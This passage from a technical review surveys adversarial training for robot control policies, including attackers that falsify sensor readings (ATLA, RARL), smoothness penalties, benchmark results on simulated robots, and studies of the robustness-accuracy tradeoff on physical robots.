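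A toy problem from the 2020 paper, with three states and two actions, shows how hard it can be to repair such a policy. Action 2 gives a reward of 1 in state 1, and action 1 gives a reward of 1 in states 2 and 3. With γ = 0.99, a policy that always picks the rewarded action earns a return of 100. An attacker that can report any state as any other can reduce this return to zero. It reports state 2 when the true state is 1, and state 1 otherwise, so the policy always picks the wrong action. A policy that picks each action with probability 1/2 earns 50 with or without an attack, because it ignores the reported state. A policy that always takes action 1 also ignores the reported state, but it earns 100 when it starts in state 2 or 3 and nothing when it starts in state 1.

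No policy that uses only the current reading does best from every starting state in this problem, although one always exists in an ordinary Markov decision process. Zhang and colleagues concluded that robust training might need a different definition of the best policy or a richer kind of policy, such as one with memory.

### Why memory helps

If the attacker follows a fixed strategy, showing each false reading with a set probability in each true state, the policy faces a partially observable Markov decision process, the standard model of acting on incomplete or noisy information. Earlier readings and actions can then help the policy infer the current state. For example, if a gridworld agent reads "cell 5" and knows that the attacker shifts readings by one cell, it could be in any of several cells. Its previous position and last move may rule out all but one.

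Zhang and colleagues used a solver to compute a controller for their gridworld with its trained attacker. The controller has eight memory states. It updates its memory as readings arrive and uses it to choose each move. It nearly cancelled the attack and earned close to the maximum reward. But it was computed for one attacker, and a new attacker trained against it might find other false readings that work.

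Exact solvers cannot handle robots with dozens of continuous readings. For these, the researchers gave the policy an LSTM, a type of neural network that carries information from one step to the next, and trained it on stretches of up to 100 steps. Schott and colleagues write in their survey that such networks also reduce the influence of a single false reading, because each decision draws on a sequence of readings.

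### Alternating training

The 2021 method, alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA), puts the learned attacker into the training loop. It works as follows:

1. Start with two untrained networks, one for the policy and one for the attacker.
2. Freeze the attacker. Run the policy in the simulator while the attacker alters its readings, and record the altered readings, the actions and the rewards. Update the policy to raise its return.
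3. Freeze the policy. Run the two networks again, and record the true states, the attacker's shifts and the negative of each reward. Update the attacker to raise its own return.
4. Go back to step 2, and repeat until the training budget runs out.

In the experiments, each network gets one update per turn. This loop approximates the max-min objective of adversarial training. Because the attacker keeps adapting, the policy cannot succeed by learning to counter one fixed pattern of false information.

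In step 2 the policy learns from the altered readings, even though the simulator could supply the true ones. Using the true readings instead gave worse results. Researchers still use this basic setup, but some use the true and altered readings for different parts of the learning. The agent in *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* tracks every state it could be in. During training, it acts on the attacked reading but learns its estimates of future return from the true state.

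ATLA takes longer than ordinary training. Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah needed 5 million simulated steps instead of 2 million, while Ant took 10 million either way. The extra steps alone do not explain ATLA's results, because Zhang and colleagues found that longer ordinary training did not improve performance under strong attacks. In *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) timed a newer implementation on HalfCheetah and found that ATLA took about 2.1 times as long as ordinary PPO for the same number of steps. They also point out that the attacker learns slowly when a robot has many sensor readings, because it must choose a shift for each one. Ant has 111 readings, compared with 11 for Hopper.

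### Results on four robots

Zhang and colleagues used an ε of 0.075 for Hopper, 0.05 for Walker2d and 0.15 for HalfCheetah and Ant. They attacked each policy in six ways:

- random noise
- the value-network gradient attack from earlier adversarial training
- an attack that changes the policy's action as much as possible at each step
- "snooping", which trains a copy of the policy from its observed behaviour, attacks the copy and reuses the altered readings on the original
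- Robust Sarsa, with 30 different settings
- the learned attacker, with 100 to 200 versions trained for each policy

The next table compares ordinary policies with the strongest version of ATLA, which has memory and a smoothness penalty. The penalty discourages the policy from changing its action much when its readings change slightly. Each figure is an average over 50 runs, and for Robust Sarsa and the learned attacker it comes from the most damaging setting.

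| Robot and training | No attack | Random noise | Value gradient | Action change | Snooping | Robust Sarsa | Learned attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, ordinary | 3167 | 2101 | 1464 | 1410 | 2234 | 794 | 636 |
| Hopper, ATLA | 3291 | 3165 | 2073 | 2814 | 2857 | 2244 | 1772 |
| Walker2d, ordinary | 4472 | 3007 | 3424 | 2869 | 2786 | 1336 | 1086 |
| Walker2d, ATLA | 3842 | 3927 | 3884 | 3836 | 3742 | 3239 | 3663 |
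| HalfCheetah, ordinary | 7117 | 5486 | 5761 | 1836 | 1637 | 489 | −660 |
| HalfCheetah, ATLA | 6157 | 6164 | 5991 | 5790 | 5785 | 4806 | 5058 |
| Ant, ordinary | 5687 | 5261 | 4934 | 1759 | 3668 | 268 | −872 |
| Ant, ATLA | 5359 | 5366 | 5295 | 5240 | 5135 | 4136 | 3765 |

Training against the attacker lowered clean return by 14% on Walker2d, 13% on HalfCheetah and 6% on Ant. Hopper's clean return rose slightly, by much less than the variation between runs. Under the worst of the six attacks, the trained policies kept between 54% (Hopper) and 84% (Walker2d) of their own clean return, while no ordinary policy kept more than 24%.

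Training did not include several of these attacks, among them Robust Sarsa and snooping, so the robustness was not specific to one way of searching for bad readings. This generalisation is limited, though, because every attack in the table alters the same readings within the same ε. The experiments did not include a larger ε or a different kind of fault, such as a dead sensor.

In the table, Robust Sarsa did more damage than the learned attacker to the trained policies on Walker2d and HalfCheetah. An optimal attacker would have done at least as much damage as Robust Sarsa, so the learned attacker did not always find the worst case, and a better search could reduce the lowest figures further. Andam and colleagues later tested their own version of ATLA, without memory or a smoothness penalty, against 2,328 learned attackers per policy. On three robots, its worst returns were lower than the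 2021 figures for the corresponding version.

### Which part did the work

The strongest policies combine training against an attacker, memory and a smoothness penalty. The 2021 paper also reports results for policies with fewer of these parts. In each cell of the table below, the first number is the clean return and the second is the lowest return under the six attacks.

| Training | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
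|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3167 / 636 | 4472 / 1086 | 7117 / −660 | 5687 / −872 |
| Ordinary, with memory | 3060 / 784 | 2785 / 1259 | 5609 / −886 | 5696 / −513 |
| Value-gradient attacks in training | 2755 / 291 | 4058 / 733 | 5241 / 447 | 3469 / −672 |
| Smoothness penalty, no attacker | 3705 / 1076 | 4487 / 2908 | 3632 / 3028 | 4292 / 2511 |
| ATLA, no memory | 2559 / 976 | 3138 / 2213 | 5417 / 2170 | 4894 / 33 |
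| ATLA, with memory | 3487 / 1224 | 3920 / 3219 | 5766 / 2485 | 5612 / 716 |
| ATLA, with memory and smoothness penalty | 3291 / 1772 | 3842 / 3239 | 6157 / 4806 | 5359 / 3765 |

Memory raised the worst return on all four robots when the network was trained with an attacker, but did little otherwise. Without an attacker, training included no false readings, so nothing taught the network to use its memory to store evidence about them.

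Training against the learned attacker also worked much better than training against value-gradient attacks, which left Hopper and Walker2d worse off under attack than ordinary training did. But it did not beat the smoothness penalty on its own. According to the text of the 2021 paper, ATLA without memory outperformed the penalty on Hopper and Walker2d, but in the paper's figures the penalty is ahead on all four robots. Adding memory puts ATLA ahead on Hopper and Walker2d only. It failed most clearly on Ant, where ATLA with memory reached 716 and the penalty alone reached 2511. The attacker on Ant has to choose 111 shifts at every step, and it probably learns too slowly to improve the policy much.

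The combination did best on every robot, and the gridworld suggests why. A robot policy can fail because its network overreacts to small changes, or because a sensible response to the false reading is wrong for the true state. The smoothness penalty addresses the overreaction, while training with memory against an attacker gives the policy a chance to recognise false readings. On HalfCheetah, the penalty alone nearly halved the clean return, and the combination avoided most of that loss.

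Reinforcement learning results vary from one training run to the next, so the researchers trained 21 policies in each setup and reported the one with median robustness. The choice of when to stop training can also matter. On Ant, the combined method's return under the Robust Sarsa attack rose from 216 a fifth of the way through training to 4136 at the end. On Hopper, it reached 3181 after four-fifths of the training and then fell to 2244.

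### An attacker that pushes the robot

Alternating training against a learned attacker is older than ATLA. Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) introduced RARL in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*. Its attacker pushes the robot but does not alter its sensor readings. They wanted policies trained in simulation to keep working when the real robot's weight or the floor's friction differed from the simulator's, so they treated such differences as extra forces. For instance, more friction than expected acts like a force on the feet against the direction of motion.

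Training alternates between the policy and the attacker, as in ATLA, but the attacker applies limited forces to Hopper's foot, both of Walker2d's feet, and HalfCheetah's torso and feet. Both the policy and the attacker observe the true state. When a cart is moving fast with an upright pole on top, for example, the attacker can learn to push the pole in the direction of travel, so the cart must speed up further or let the pole fall. A push the other way would do less harm, because the cart could slow down.

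A RARL attacker pushes the robot but leaves its readings accurate. If the attacker's strategy is fixed, its pushes are in effect part of the physics, so the policy still faces an ordinary Markov decision process and a policy without memory can be optimal. An ATLA attacker falsifies the readings, so the policy has to work out the true state as well as how to respond.

Without an attacker, RARL policies performed about as well as ordinarily trained ones, or better. The best RARL policy earned 5444 on HalfCheetah, compared with 5093 for the best ordinary policy, and 5854 on Walker2d, compared with 5418. On Hopper, a simulated swimmer and a balancing pole, the two methods were within about 1% of each other. Pinto and colleagues then froze the policies and trained new attackers against them, and the RARL policies did better. They also did better when the researchers changed the robot's mass or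 the friction of the ground, which had stayed constant during training. This tests unseen conditions more broadly than ATLA's evaluation did, but it compares RARL only with ordinary training. The method also relies on the assumption that such changes resemble pushes.

Pinto and colleagues warn that very strong forces make learning unstable. *Taming the Adversary* (2026) describes a related problem, in which the attacker learns faster than the policy and overwhelms it with violent pushes. To prevent this, the paper divides the harm done over a run by the total squared force used, so the attacker gains nothing from force that does not cause proportionate harm.

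*RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared these methods with others under common conditions. Among the 14 robust methods in one part of the benchmark, ATLA with memory and smoothing did best against changes to the robot's observations and against changes to its actions, though its designers had targeted only observations. Against changes to the robot's physics, which RARL was designed to handle, the best method had no attacker and instead varied quantities such as friction at random during training. What an attacker targets in training therefore doesn't reliably predict which changes the resulting policy will handle well.

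The gains were also smaller under harsher conditions. The benchmark uses a scale where 100 is a reference level of good performance. Across 20 algorithms, the robust ones led the ordinary ones by 10.3 points at the mildest of four levels of disturbance and by 5.1 at the harshest. Chen and colleagues also subjected a simulated Hopper to altered physics, faulty actuators, outside forces and delays all at once. The ATLA policy fell below half of its undisturbed score. Delay alone, which training against a sensor attacker had not prepared it for, cut that score by about two-thirds.

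## Simulated robots: smoother policies and the choice of attack strength

ATLA needs extra simulated runs to train its attacker. The smoothness penalty in the strongest ATLA policies comes from a cheaper approach that needs no attacker. The training algorithm adds a term to its usual loss, the quantity that it tries to reduce:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ × penalty

The penalty is large when a perturbation within the allowed set could change the policy's action a lot or make it worse. The weight λ sets how much the penalty counts compared with ordinary return. If λ is too small, the policy stays fragile, and if it is too large, the robot hardly reacts to its sensors.

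### Three penalties

Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, compare three such penalties. The oldest is SA-Reg, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2020 together with the SA-MDP. It penalises any change of action:

SA-Reg = average over states s of max_{ŝ ∈ B(s)} D(π(· | s), π(· | ŝ))

D is the total variation distance between two sets of action probabilities. It is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they have no action in common. A robot policy usually outputs an average action μ and adds random noise with covariance Σ. For such policies, Zhang and colleagues replace D with a quantity that is easier to compute, the squared shift in the average action relative to the noise:

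½ (μ(ŝ) − μ(s))ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ(ŝ) − μ(s))

A gradient search for the reading ŝ with the largest shift cannot start from the true reading, because the shift and its gradient are both zero there. Zhang and colleagues either add random noise to the search or use convex relaxation, which computes limits on the network's output that hold for every reading in B(s). An efficient relaxation takes only a constant factor longer than an ordinary evaluation of the network.

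RADIAL, from 2021, also considers whether a change of action would do harm. It uses the advantage A(s, a), which is how much better action a is than the policy's average behaviour in state s. Convex relaxation gives the lowest and highest probability that an attack could produce for each action. RADIAL then constructs a pessimistic policy, π_wc, that gives better-than-average actions their lowest probability and worse-than-average actions their highest. Leaving aside a clipping step that keeps updates small, the penalty is

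RADIAL = −average of A(s, a), with a drawn from π_wc

WocaR-RL, from 2022, looks further ahead. It trains an extra network to estimate Q_wc(s, a), the return from taking action a now if an attacker does its worst from then on. The penalty, again without clipping, is

WocaR-RL = −average of Q_wc(s, a), with a drawn from the policy π

The extra network learns from the equation

Q_wc(s, a) = E[r + γ min_{a′} Q_wc(s′, a′)]

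where the minimum covers every action that some reading in B(s′) could trigger.

The earlier choice between a bridge and a detour shows how these penalties differ. A policy that steps onto the bridge whatever its reading is gets no SA-Reg penalty for that step, even though an attack could make it fall off later. WocaR-RL gives the bridge a worst-case value of 0 and the detour a worst-case value of 6, so it pushes the policy towards the detour.

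All three penalties use states recorded during ordinary training runs. A penalty needs only the networks' outputs for false versions of those states, whereas ATLA has to simulate attacked runs to find out how they end. Andam and colleagues trained each policy for 2 million simulated steps, compared with 5 million for ATLA on the same three robots. Training with a single penalty took 2.2 to 2.5 hours.

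In Zhang and colleagues' 2020 tests, SA-Reg succeeded where adding perturbed readings had failed. On Humanoid, it raised the lowest return across five attacks from 884 to 6074, and the return without an attack from 5271 to 6624. Those tests did not include the learned attacker.

### How much return an attack can take away

Zhang and colleagues justified SA-Reg with an upper limit on the return that an attacker can take from a policy. Andam and colleagues found a mistake in the constant and proved a corrected version:

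J(π) − J(π_wc) ≤ [2 max|R| / (1 − γ)²] × average D

J(π) is the policy's return without an attack, and J(π_wc) is its return under the best possible attacker. Max|R| is the largest absolute value of any single reward. D is how much the attack changes the policy's action probabilities, averaged over the states the policy visits without an attack.

The proof adds two losses. The first comes from the attacked policy taking different actions in the states it would have visited anyway, and is at most 2 max|R| / (1 − γ) times the average change. The second comes from those actions leading it to different states, and is at most 2γ max|R| / (1 − γ)² times the average change. The 2020 proof omitted the factor 1 / (1 − γ) from the first loss. It also used the largest change in any state, whereas the new bound and the training penalty both use an average.

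Suppose every reward is between −1 and 1, γ is 0.99, and an attack changes the policy's action probabilities by 0.01 on average. The constant is then 2 / (1 − 0.99)² = 20,000, so the bound is 20,000 × 0.01 = 200. With these rewards, every return lies between −100 and 100, so no attack could lower it by more than 200 anyway, and the bound is uninformative. To guarantee a loss of at most 10, the average change would have to be 0.0005 or less.

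The bound is so loose because it covers the worst case for every changed action. With γ = 0.99, rewards count for roughly 100 steps, and a 1% change at each step adds up to about one changed action. In the worst case, that one action turns the best possible future into the worst possible one. A walking robot can usually correct a single bad step, so the real loss is often much smaller. The bound is still useful for training, since reducing the average change also reduces the most reward an attacker could take away. The error in the old constant makes little practical difference, as the old formula gives about 198 in this example.

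Andam and colleagues also derive bounds for the other two penalties. For RADIAL, the bound is

J(π) − J(π_wc) ≤ RADIAL / (1 − γ) + [2γ max|A| / (1 − γ)²] × average D

The first term is the RADIAL penalty and the second contains SA-Reg's measure of change. The WocaR-RL bound has the same structure. This is a reason to combine either penalty with SA-Reg, which researchers had already found helpful in practice. However, the bound is too loose to predict how much the combination will help.

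A stronger guarantee is possible when the policy chooses from a short list of actions. In *Improve Robustness of Reinforcement Learning against Observation Perturbations*, Nie, Ji and colleagues (2024) build a network in which no action's score can change by more than the largest change in any input. If the best action's score exceeds the second-best's by more than 2ε, no perturbation within ε can reverse their order, because the higher score can fall by at most ε and the lower can rise by at most ε. This margin certifies the action in that state without searching for attacks. The method does not apply to the robots here, which choose continuous forces. Nie and colleagues also argue that smoothness penalties can limit what a network can learn, especially when ε is large.

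### Adjusting the weight during training

Developers usually try several values of λ, pick the best and keep it fixed throughout training. Andam and colleagues instead have the developer state how much return an attack may cost, such as 20% of the policy's current return. They call this approach robustness as a constraint, or RaC. After each batch of runs, the algorithm changes λ by the rule

λ ← max(0, λ + ν(C − Δ))

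C is the estimated upper bound on the loss, Δ is the loss the developer will tolerate, and ν sets the size of each adjustment. The weight λ rises while C exceeds Δ and falls once C is below Δ. In the worked example, a policy with a return of 100 and a tolerance of 20% has Δ = 20 and C = 200, so λ rises. λ starts to fall only when the average change drops below 0.001.

Such a large constant could make the penalty overwhelm the ordinary objective. To limit this, Andam and colleagues use the largest reward seen in the latest runs, which may be smaller than the largest one possible. They also rescale the penalty's gradient to the same length as the gradient for ordinary return before applying λ. Separately, they cap λ, which could otherwise grow without limit.

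RaC-SA applies the rule to the SA-Reg bound, and RaC-Radial applies it to the RADIAL bound. A third method, RaC-Mono, has no fixed tolerance and is meant to keep the worst-case return from falling from one policy update to the next. None of the three is guaranteed to meet its target, because the algorithm drops part of the bound to keep training stable. The researchers also still had to tune the cap on λ and the adjustment rate.

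### Testing with 2,328 attackers per policy

A policy that resists one learned attacker may only have met a badly trained one. Learned attackers are sensitive to their training settings, so Andam and colleagues trained 2,328 of them against each policy, each with different settings. Earlier studies had used between 30 and 216. The attackers came from three families:

- 432 used Robust Sarsa.
- 600 used SA-RL, the learned attacker from ATLA.
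- 1,296 used PA-AD, in which a network chooses how to push the policy's action and a separate calculation finds a reading that does so. This helps with a robot like Ant, which has 111 readings but only 8 action values.

The researchers ran each attack for 1,000 episodes. Testing one training method on one robot took about 1,382 CPU-hours, and the full comparison of eight methods on three robots took about 33,168. These figures exclude training the policies and the earlier tests used to select which policies to evaluate.

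In the table, each cell gives the clean return and then the lowest return across the three families.

| Training | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| SA-Reg | 4903 / 3796 | 3555 / 1129 | 6129 / 401 |
| RaC-SA | 4983 / 4802 | 2276 / 1074 | 5763 / 3866 |
| RADIAL | 4054 / 4028 | 3487 / 859 | 3114 / 543 |
| RADIAL with SA-Reg | 5272 / 4614 | 2877 / 1054 | 4588 / 3977 |
| RaC-Radial | 5903 / 3728 | 2617 / 1487 | 5585 / 4644 |
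| WocaR-RL | 5666 / −89 | 3317 / 596 | 6403 / 185 |
| WocaR-RL with SA-Reg | 4786 / 4397 | 3147 / 1151 | 4800 / 4444 |
| RaC-Mono | 5335 / 4670 | 2782 / 1157 | 4434 / 1603 |

Adding SA-Reg raised the worst return of both RADIAL and WocaR-RL on every robot. On HalfCheetah and Walker2d, WocaR-RL alone was nearly useless under attack, but with SA-Reg it kept more than 90% of its clean return.

The evidence for adjusting λ is more mixed. An RaC method had the highest worst return on each robot, but the best RaC method was not the same on every robot. RaC-SA beat SA-Reg by over 3,400 points on Walker2d but did slightly worse on Hopper. On Hopper, each RaC method also had a lower clean return than its closest fixed-weight counterpart. Many of the smaller differences in the table are within the variation between episodes. For example, RaC-Radial's return of 4644 on Walker2d has a standard deviation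 of 1333.

The tolerance predicted the actual loss poorly. RaC-SA's Hopper policy had a tolerance of 20% but lost 53% of its return under attack, while its HalfCheetah policy had a tolerance of 50% and lost only 4%. These comparisons are rough, because the table counts all rewards equally while the constraint discounts later ones. A stricter tolerance did not reliably raise the return under attack. Under the Robust Sarsa attack, RaC-Radial's return on HalfCheetah was 888 with a tolerance of 10%, 4680 with 20% and 3769 with 50%.

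No family of attackers was consistently the strongest. Robust Sarsa did the most damage in 13 of the 24 combinations of method and robot, SA-RL in 8 and PA-AD in 3, although PA-AD used the most attackers and computing time. Without PA-AD, however, RaC-Mono's worst measured return on Walker2d would have been 2667 instead of 1603.

As in the ATLA tests, every attack stayed within the ε used in training, so the results do not cover larger or different perturbations. Of the policies that passed earlier checks, Andam and colleagues reported the one that did best under attack, so a typical training run could be worse. The ATLA study reported the median of 21 runs. Andam and colleagues did not include an ATLA policy in their comparison, so it does not show which of the two approaches is more robust.

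### Matching the attack to the state

Penalties, like attackers, need a perturbation size small enough that the policy can still learn but large enough to affect what it learns. A common compromise is to start with a small perturbation and increase it during training. For the penalties with a fixed λ, Andam and colleagues raised ε from zero to its full value, which it reached three-quarters of the way through training.

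Such a schedule still applies the same limit in every state. In January 2026, Schott and colleagues proposed reward-preserving attacks, which vary the limit with the situation. The attacker must always leave open a fixed share, α, of what it could take away:

Q_attack(s, a) ≥ Q_worst(s, a) + α [Q_clean(s, a) − Q_worst(s, a)]

Each Q is the best return a policy adapted to the conditions could achieve after taking action a in state s. Q_clean assumes no attack, Q_worst assumes the strongest allowed attack, and Q_attack assumes the attack in question. If the best return is 10 without an attack and 0 under the strongest one, α = 0.6 means some policy must still be able to earn 6. The attacker can therefore use larger perturbations on open ground than on a narrow bridge.

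α also affects which route the policy learns. In the earlier example, the bridge was worth 10 without an attack and 0 under the worst attack, and the detour was worth 8 and 6. If the attacker always goes exactly to its limit, the bridge is worth 10α and the detour 6 + 2α. At α = 0.6, the bridge is worth 6 and the detour 7.2, so the policy takes the detour. Above α = 0.75, it takes the bridge.

The size of the perturbation set still matters. If the strongest attack can reduce both routes to 0, they are worth 10α and 8α, so the bridge scores higher at any α above zero. The policy may learn to recover from perturbations on the bridge, but training gives it no incentive to avoid the bridge.

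Nobody knows the best possible policy for a complex robot, so the practical version estimates returns for a slowly updated copy of the current policy. Each training step goes as follows:

1. A network predicts the return for different perturbation sizes in the current state.
2. The program checks 40 sizes and finds the largest one that leaves the required share of the return.
3. It draws the actual size at random, with a 99% chance of staying within that limit. Most draws are much smaller, about a fifth of the limit on average.
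4. It shifts the robot's readings by that amount, in the direction that most lowers the estimated value of the robot's action.
5. The policy and the prediction network both learn from the result.

The rare draws above the limit expose the policy to harder attacks. They also give the prediction network data on larger perturbations, which it needs to set the limit accurately.

Schott and colleagues tested this on HalfCheetah. They first trained a policy without attacks for 20 million steps, then continued for 30 million steps under attack, using three random seeds for each setting. Policies trained at one fixed perturbation size did well at that size but were less robust at much smaller or larger ones. Policies trained on sizes drawn uniformly at random were robust across a wider range. Under the main attack, the reward-preserving method with α = 0.6 earned higher returns than both at every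 perturbation size tested, and also without an attack. With two other attack methods, policies trained for a particular size sometimes did slightly better than the reward-preserving method at that size, but worse without an attack or against larger perturbations.

These results support varying attack strength by state, but they come from one robot. The tests used random shifts or single gradient steps as attacks, and none of the three families of learned attackers. The researchers also chose α after comparing several values on the same kinds of test, which may favour their method.

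### An attacker without its own training runs

ATLA uses PPO, which learns from each batch of experience and then discards it. Other algorithms, such as soft actor-critic (SAC), store experience and reuse it many times, so they need fewer simulated steps. Adding a learned attacker to SAC is awkward because the attacker has to learn from runs against a fixed policy, while SAC keeps changing the policy.

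Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues (2025), in *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness*, avoid the attacker's separate runs with virtual alternative training (VALT). For any fixed policy, the attacker's expected return is the negative of the policy's, so the attacker needs no value estimates of its own. SAC already trains a network to estimate the return from each action in each state. VALT uses these estimates to find false readings that lead the policy to actions with low value in the true state. The network's training targets include the expected effect of future attacks, so the attacker also takes later steps into account.

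One version of VALT takes two gradient steps to find a harmful reading and mixes the result with random readings. Another trains a small network to produce readings with probabilities that follow

ν(ŝ | s) ∝ p(ŝ | s) exp(−V(s, ŝ) / T)

Here p is the uniform distribution over the allowed readings, and V(s, ŝ) is the value of showing the policy ŝ when the true state is s. A low T concentrates the attack on the most harmful readings, and a high T makes it nearly random. Nakanishi and colleagues suggest that this softer attacker makes learning more stable than alternately training two networks to defeat each other.

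VALT needed 1 million simulated steps on HalfCheetah, 0.5 million on Hopper, 1.5 million on Walker2d and 3 million on Ant, the same as ordinary SAC. SAC with a separately trained attacker needed 6, 5.5, 6.5 and 13 million, respectively. VALT saves simulated steps, but its gradient search adds computation to each update.

The table gives each policy's clean return and its lowest return across the attacks.

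| Training with SAC | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10985 / −51 | 3199 / 2979 | 5866 / 337 | 6583 / −1953 |
| SA-Reg only | 6350 / 2026 | 3237 / 2947 | 5840 / 5180 | 6790 / 68 |
| Separately trained attacker | 7487 / 1823 | 3359 / 3198 | 3493 / 1343 | 6351 / −354 |
| VALT, gradient search | 6027 / 4647 | 3297 / 3212 | 5901 / 3442 | 6332 / 1487 |
| VALT, attacker network | 5881 / 3584 | 3228 / 2986 | 5604 / 4981 | 6719 / 2757 |

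VALT's clearest gains were on HalfCheetah and Ant, where it also used SA-Reg. On Hopper, ordinary SAC was already robust, and on Walker2d, SA-Reg alone had the highest worst return. How much robustness a penalty gives can depend heavily on the learning algorithm. With SAC, SA-Reg had a worst return of 5180 on Walker2d, but Andam and colleagues measured 401 for their PPO version at the same ε. On Ant, PPO with SA-Reg and memory had a worst return of 3196, better than either version of VALT, though it trained for 10 million steps.

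Attack strength caused problems here too. When Nakanishi and colleagues attacked the readings throughout data collection on Ant, the version with an attacker network became too pessimistic and training broke down. Mixing attacked and clean readings in equal parts generally worked well. In their tests, WocaR-RL with SAC learned well at first, then collapsed on all four robots as the perturbations grew.

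On HalfCheetah and Ant, the gradient-search version was most vulnerable to the kind of attack used in its own training, a gradient search guided by the policy's value estimates. Separately trained attackers did less damage. An attacker who can copy the value network therefore has an advantage, even though the robot does not need that network after training.

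## Mobile robots and the cost in ordinary performance

Robust training lowered the clean return of many of the simulated robots above, in some cases by almost half. In *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning*, Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2021) measured how such a loss affects a physical robot and concluded that the robustness was not worth the loss. Their networks learned from labelled examples rather than by reinforcement learning, so the results apply only indirectly to the policies discussed so far.

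### A robot that follows its operator

The robot had four wheels, a camera and a LiDAR, which measures distances with a laser. An operator switched it on and off with hand gestures, and when it was on, it followed the operator from about one metre away. One network recognised the gestures and another turned laser scans into motor commands.

The gesture network was a standard image classifier trained on a large collection of photographs. The researchers then retrained its last few layers on 1,825 images showing an "enable" gesture, a "disable" gesture or neither. In the adversarial versions, a one-step gradient attack could change each pixel by up to 1 or 2 brightness levels out of 256, too little for people to see.

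The driving network took 541 distance readings and picked one of seven commands, such as "stay" or "forward". It learned from 2,705 labelled scans. Here the researchers replaced the usual small perturbations with safety domains, which are sets of scans on which the network must never choose a forward command because something is within 20 centimetres of the robot's front. The training loss was

average loss on labelled scans + λ × average over domains of the highest loss in the domain

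The researchers calculated an upper limit on each maximum loss by passing whole ranges of readings through the network. A network that passes this check provably does not drive the robot forward on any scan in the domains. Level 1 required three neighbouring beams to detect the object, and level 2 only one. Level 3 also covered scans in which the other beams read up to 4 metres instead of 3.

The researchers then tested each network in seven scenarios. For gestures, they counted misreadings that switched the robot on or off. For driving, they counted the scenarios the robot completed correctly.

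| Network | Training | Validation accuracy, no attack | Result on the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gestures | Ordinary | 98.4% | 2 wrong switches |
| Gestures | Pixel changes up to 1 | 92.8% | 2 wrong switches |
| Gestures | Pixel changes up to 2 | 71.9% | 18 wrong switches |
| Driving | Ordinary | 84.7% | 7 of 7 completed |
| Driving | Safety level 1 | 76.8% | 5 of 7 completed |
| Driving | Safety level 2 | 73.4% | 4 of 7 completed |
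| Driving | Safety level 3 | 53.2% | 0 of 7 completed |

The ordinary driving network completed every scenario, but a crafted scan could make it drive forward when a large object was 10 centimetres ahead. The safer networks were immune to that attack but performed worse in ordinary driving.

Lechner and colleagues distinguish three kinds of error. A transient error is an isolated wrong answer among right ones, a conditional error affects one region of inputs, and a systematic error affects all of them. They class the gesture errors, which were spread across the scenarios, as transient. The driving errors were conditional. At levels 1 and 2 the robot failed only while moving forward, for example in a narrow hallway, where the scans resemble those in the safety domains. They also prove that this kind of training tends to cause conditional errors, but the proof assumes most of its conclusion,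 because it takes as given that the loss on ordinary data is at least as high as the limit enforced inside the domains.

An output filter could have enforced the same driving rule by replacing "forward" with "stay" whenever a scan fell inside a safety domain. It would leave the ordinary network's commands unchanged on every other scan. According to the paper's analysis, the retrained networks made their errors just outside the domains, where this filter would never act. The experiments did not include such a filter. It is possible because the driving rule is a simple condition on distances, and nobody can write a comparable rule for images of gestures.

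### Larger networks and newer methods

A year later, Lechner, Amini and colleagues (2022) tested 456 models in *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning* to see whether the earlier conclusion still held with newer methods. These models also learned from labelled data.

In one task, networks learned to steer from recordings of a human driver in summer and winter. Each then drove a simulated car 100 times in each of four conditions: summer, winter, autumn and night. Most ordinary networks completed all 200 summer and winter runs without leaving the road. After training against the largest pixel changes, no network drove safely. A bigger network and a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, coped better than the small original. But no adversarially trained network could handle autumn or night, so resistance to small pixel changes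 did not carry over to new lighting and scenery.

The gesture task gave a more encouraging result. The table shows accuracy on 459 new test images without an attack, and on separate validation images when an attacker could change each pixel by up to 8 levels.

| Network | Training | No attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, 24 million parameters | Ordinary | 93.5% | 2.3% |
| ResNet50, 24 million parameters | Adversarial | 51.8% | 60.7% |
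| Large vision transformer, 304 million | Ordinary | 85.9% | 20.8% |
| Large vision transformer, 304 million | Adversarial | 47.2% | 58.0% |
| Large vision transformer, 304 million | Adversarial, with disturbed weights | 88.9% | 89.7% |

The method in the last row also disturbs the network's own weights during training. Its network was about 5 points less accurate than the best ordinary one, a small vision transformer with 94.1% accuracy. It was slightly more accurate than the ordinary network of the same size, though the gap is within the variation between runs. Lechner and colleagues conclude that the loss in clean accuracy still outweighs the gain in robustness by an order of magnitude. This conclusion fits the driving results but not this row of the table.

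A larger network helped the laser-guided robot less. Widening the network from 360,000 to 5.7 million parameters raised accuracy at safety level 2 from 76.3% to 78.5%, still below the 80% it seemed to need, based on the earlier robot tests.

### Why robustness can cost accuracy

Better training methods may not be able to remove these losses. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proves that for some classification problems, no method can make a model robust without reducing its ordinary accuracy.

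In their example, a classifier has to predict a label y that is equally likely to be +1 or −1. It receives one strong feature, x₁, which equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. It also receives d weak features, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1, where η is small.

With p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the sign of a single weak feature is right only about 51% of the time. The average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign is right 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can shift every feature by up to ε = 2η = 0.06 can't flip the sign of the strong feature, which is +1 or −1, but can move the mean of every weak feature from ηy to −ηy. The sign of their average is then wrong 99.9% of the time.

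The theorem states that any classifier with a clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ has an accuracy under this attack of at most

δ × p / (1 − p)

For a clean accuracy of 99%, δ is 0.01 and the limit is 0.01 × 0.95 / 0.05 = 19%. The reasoning goes as follows:

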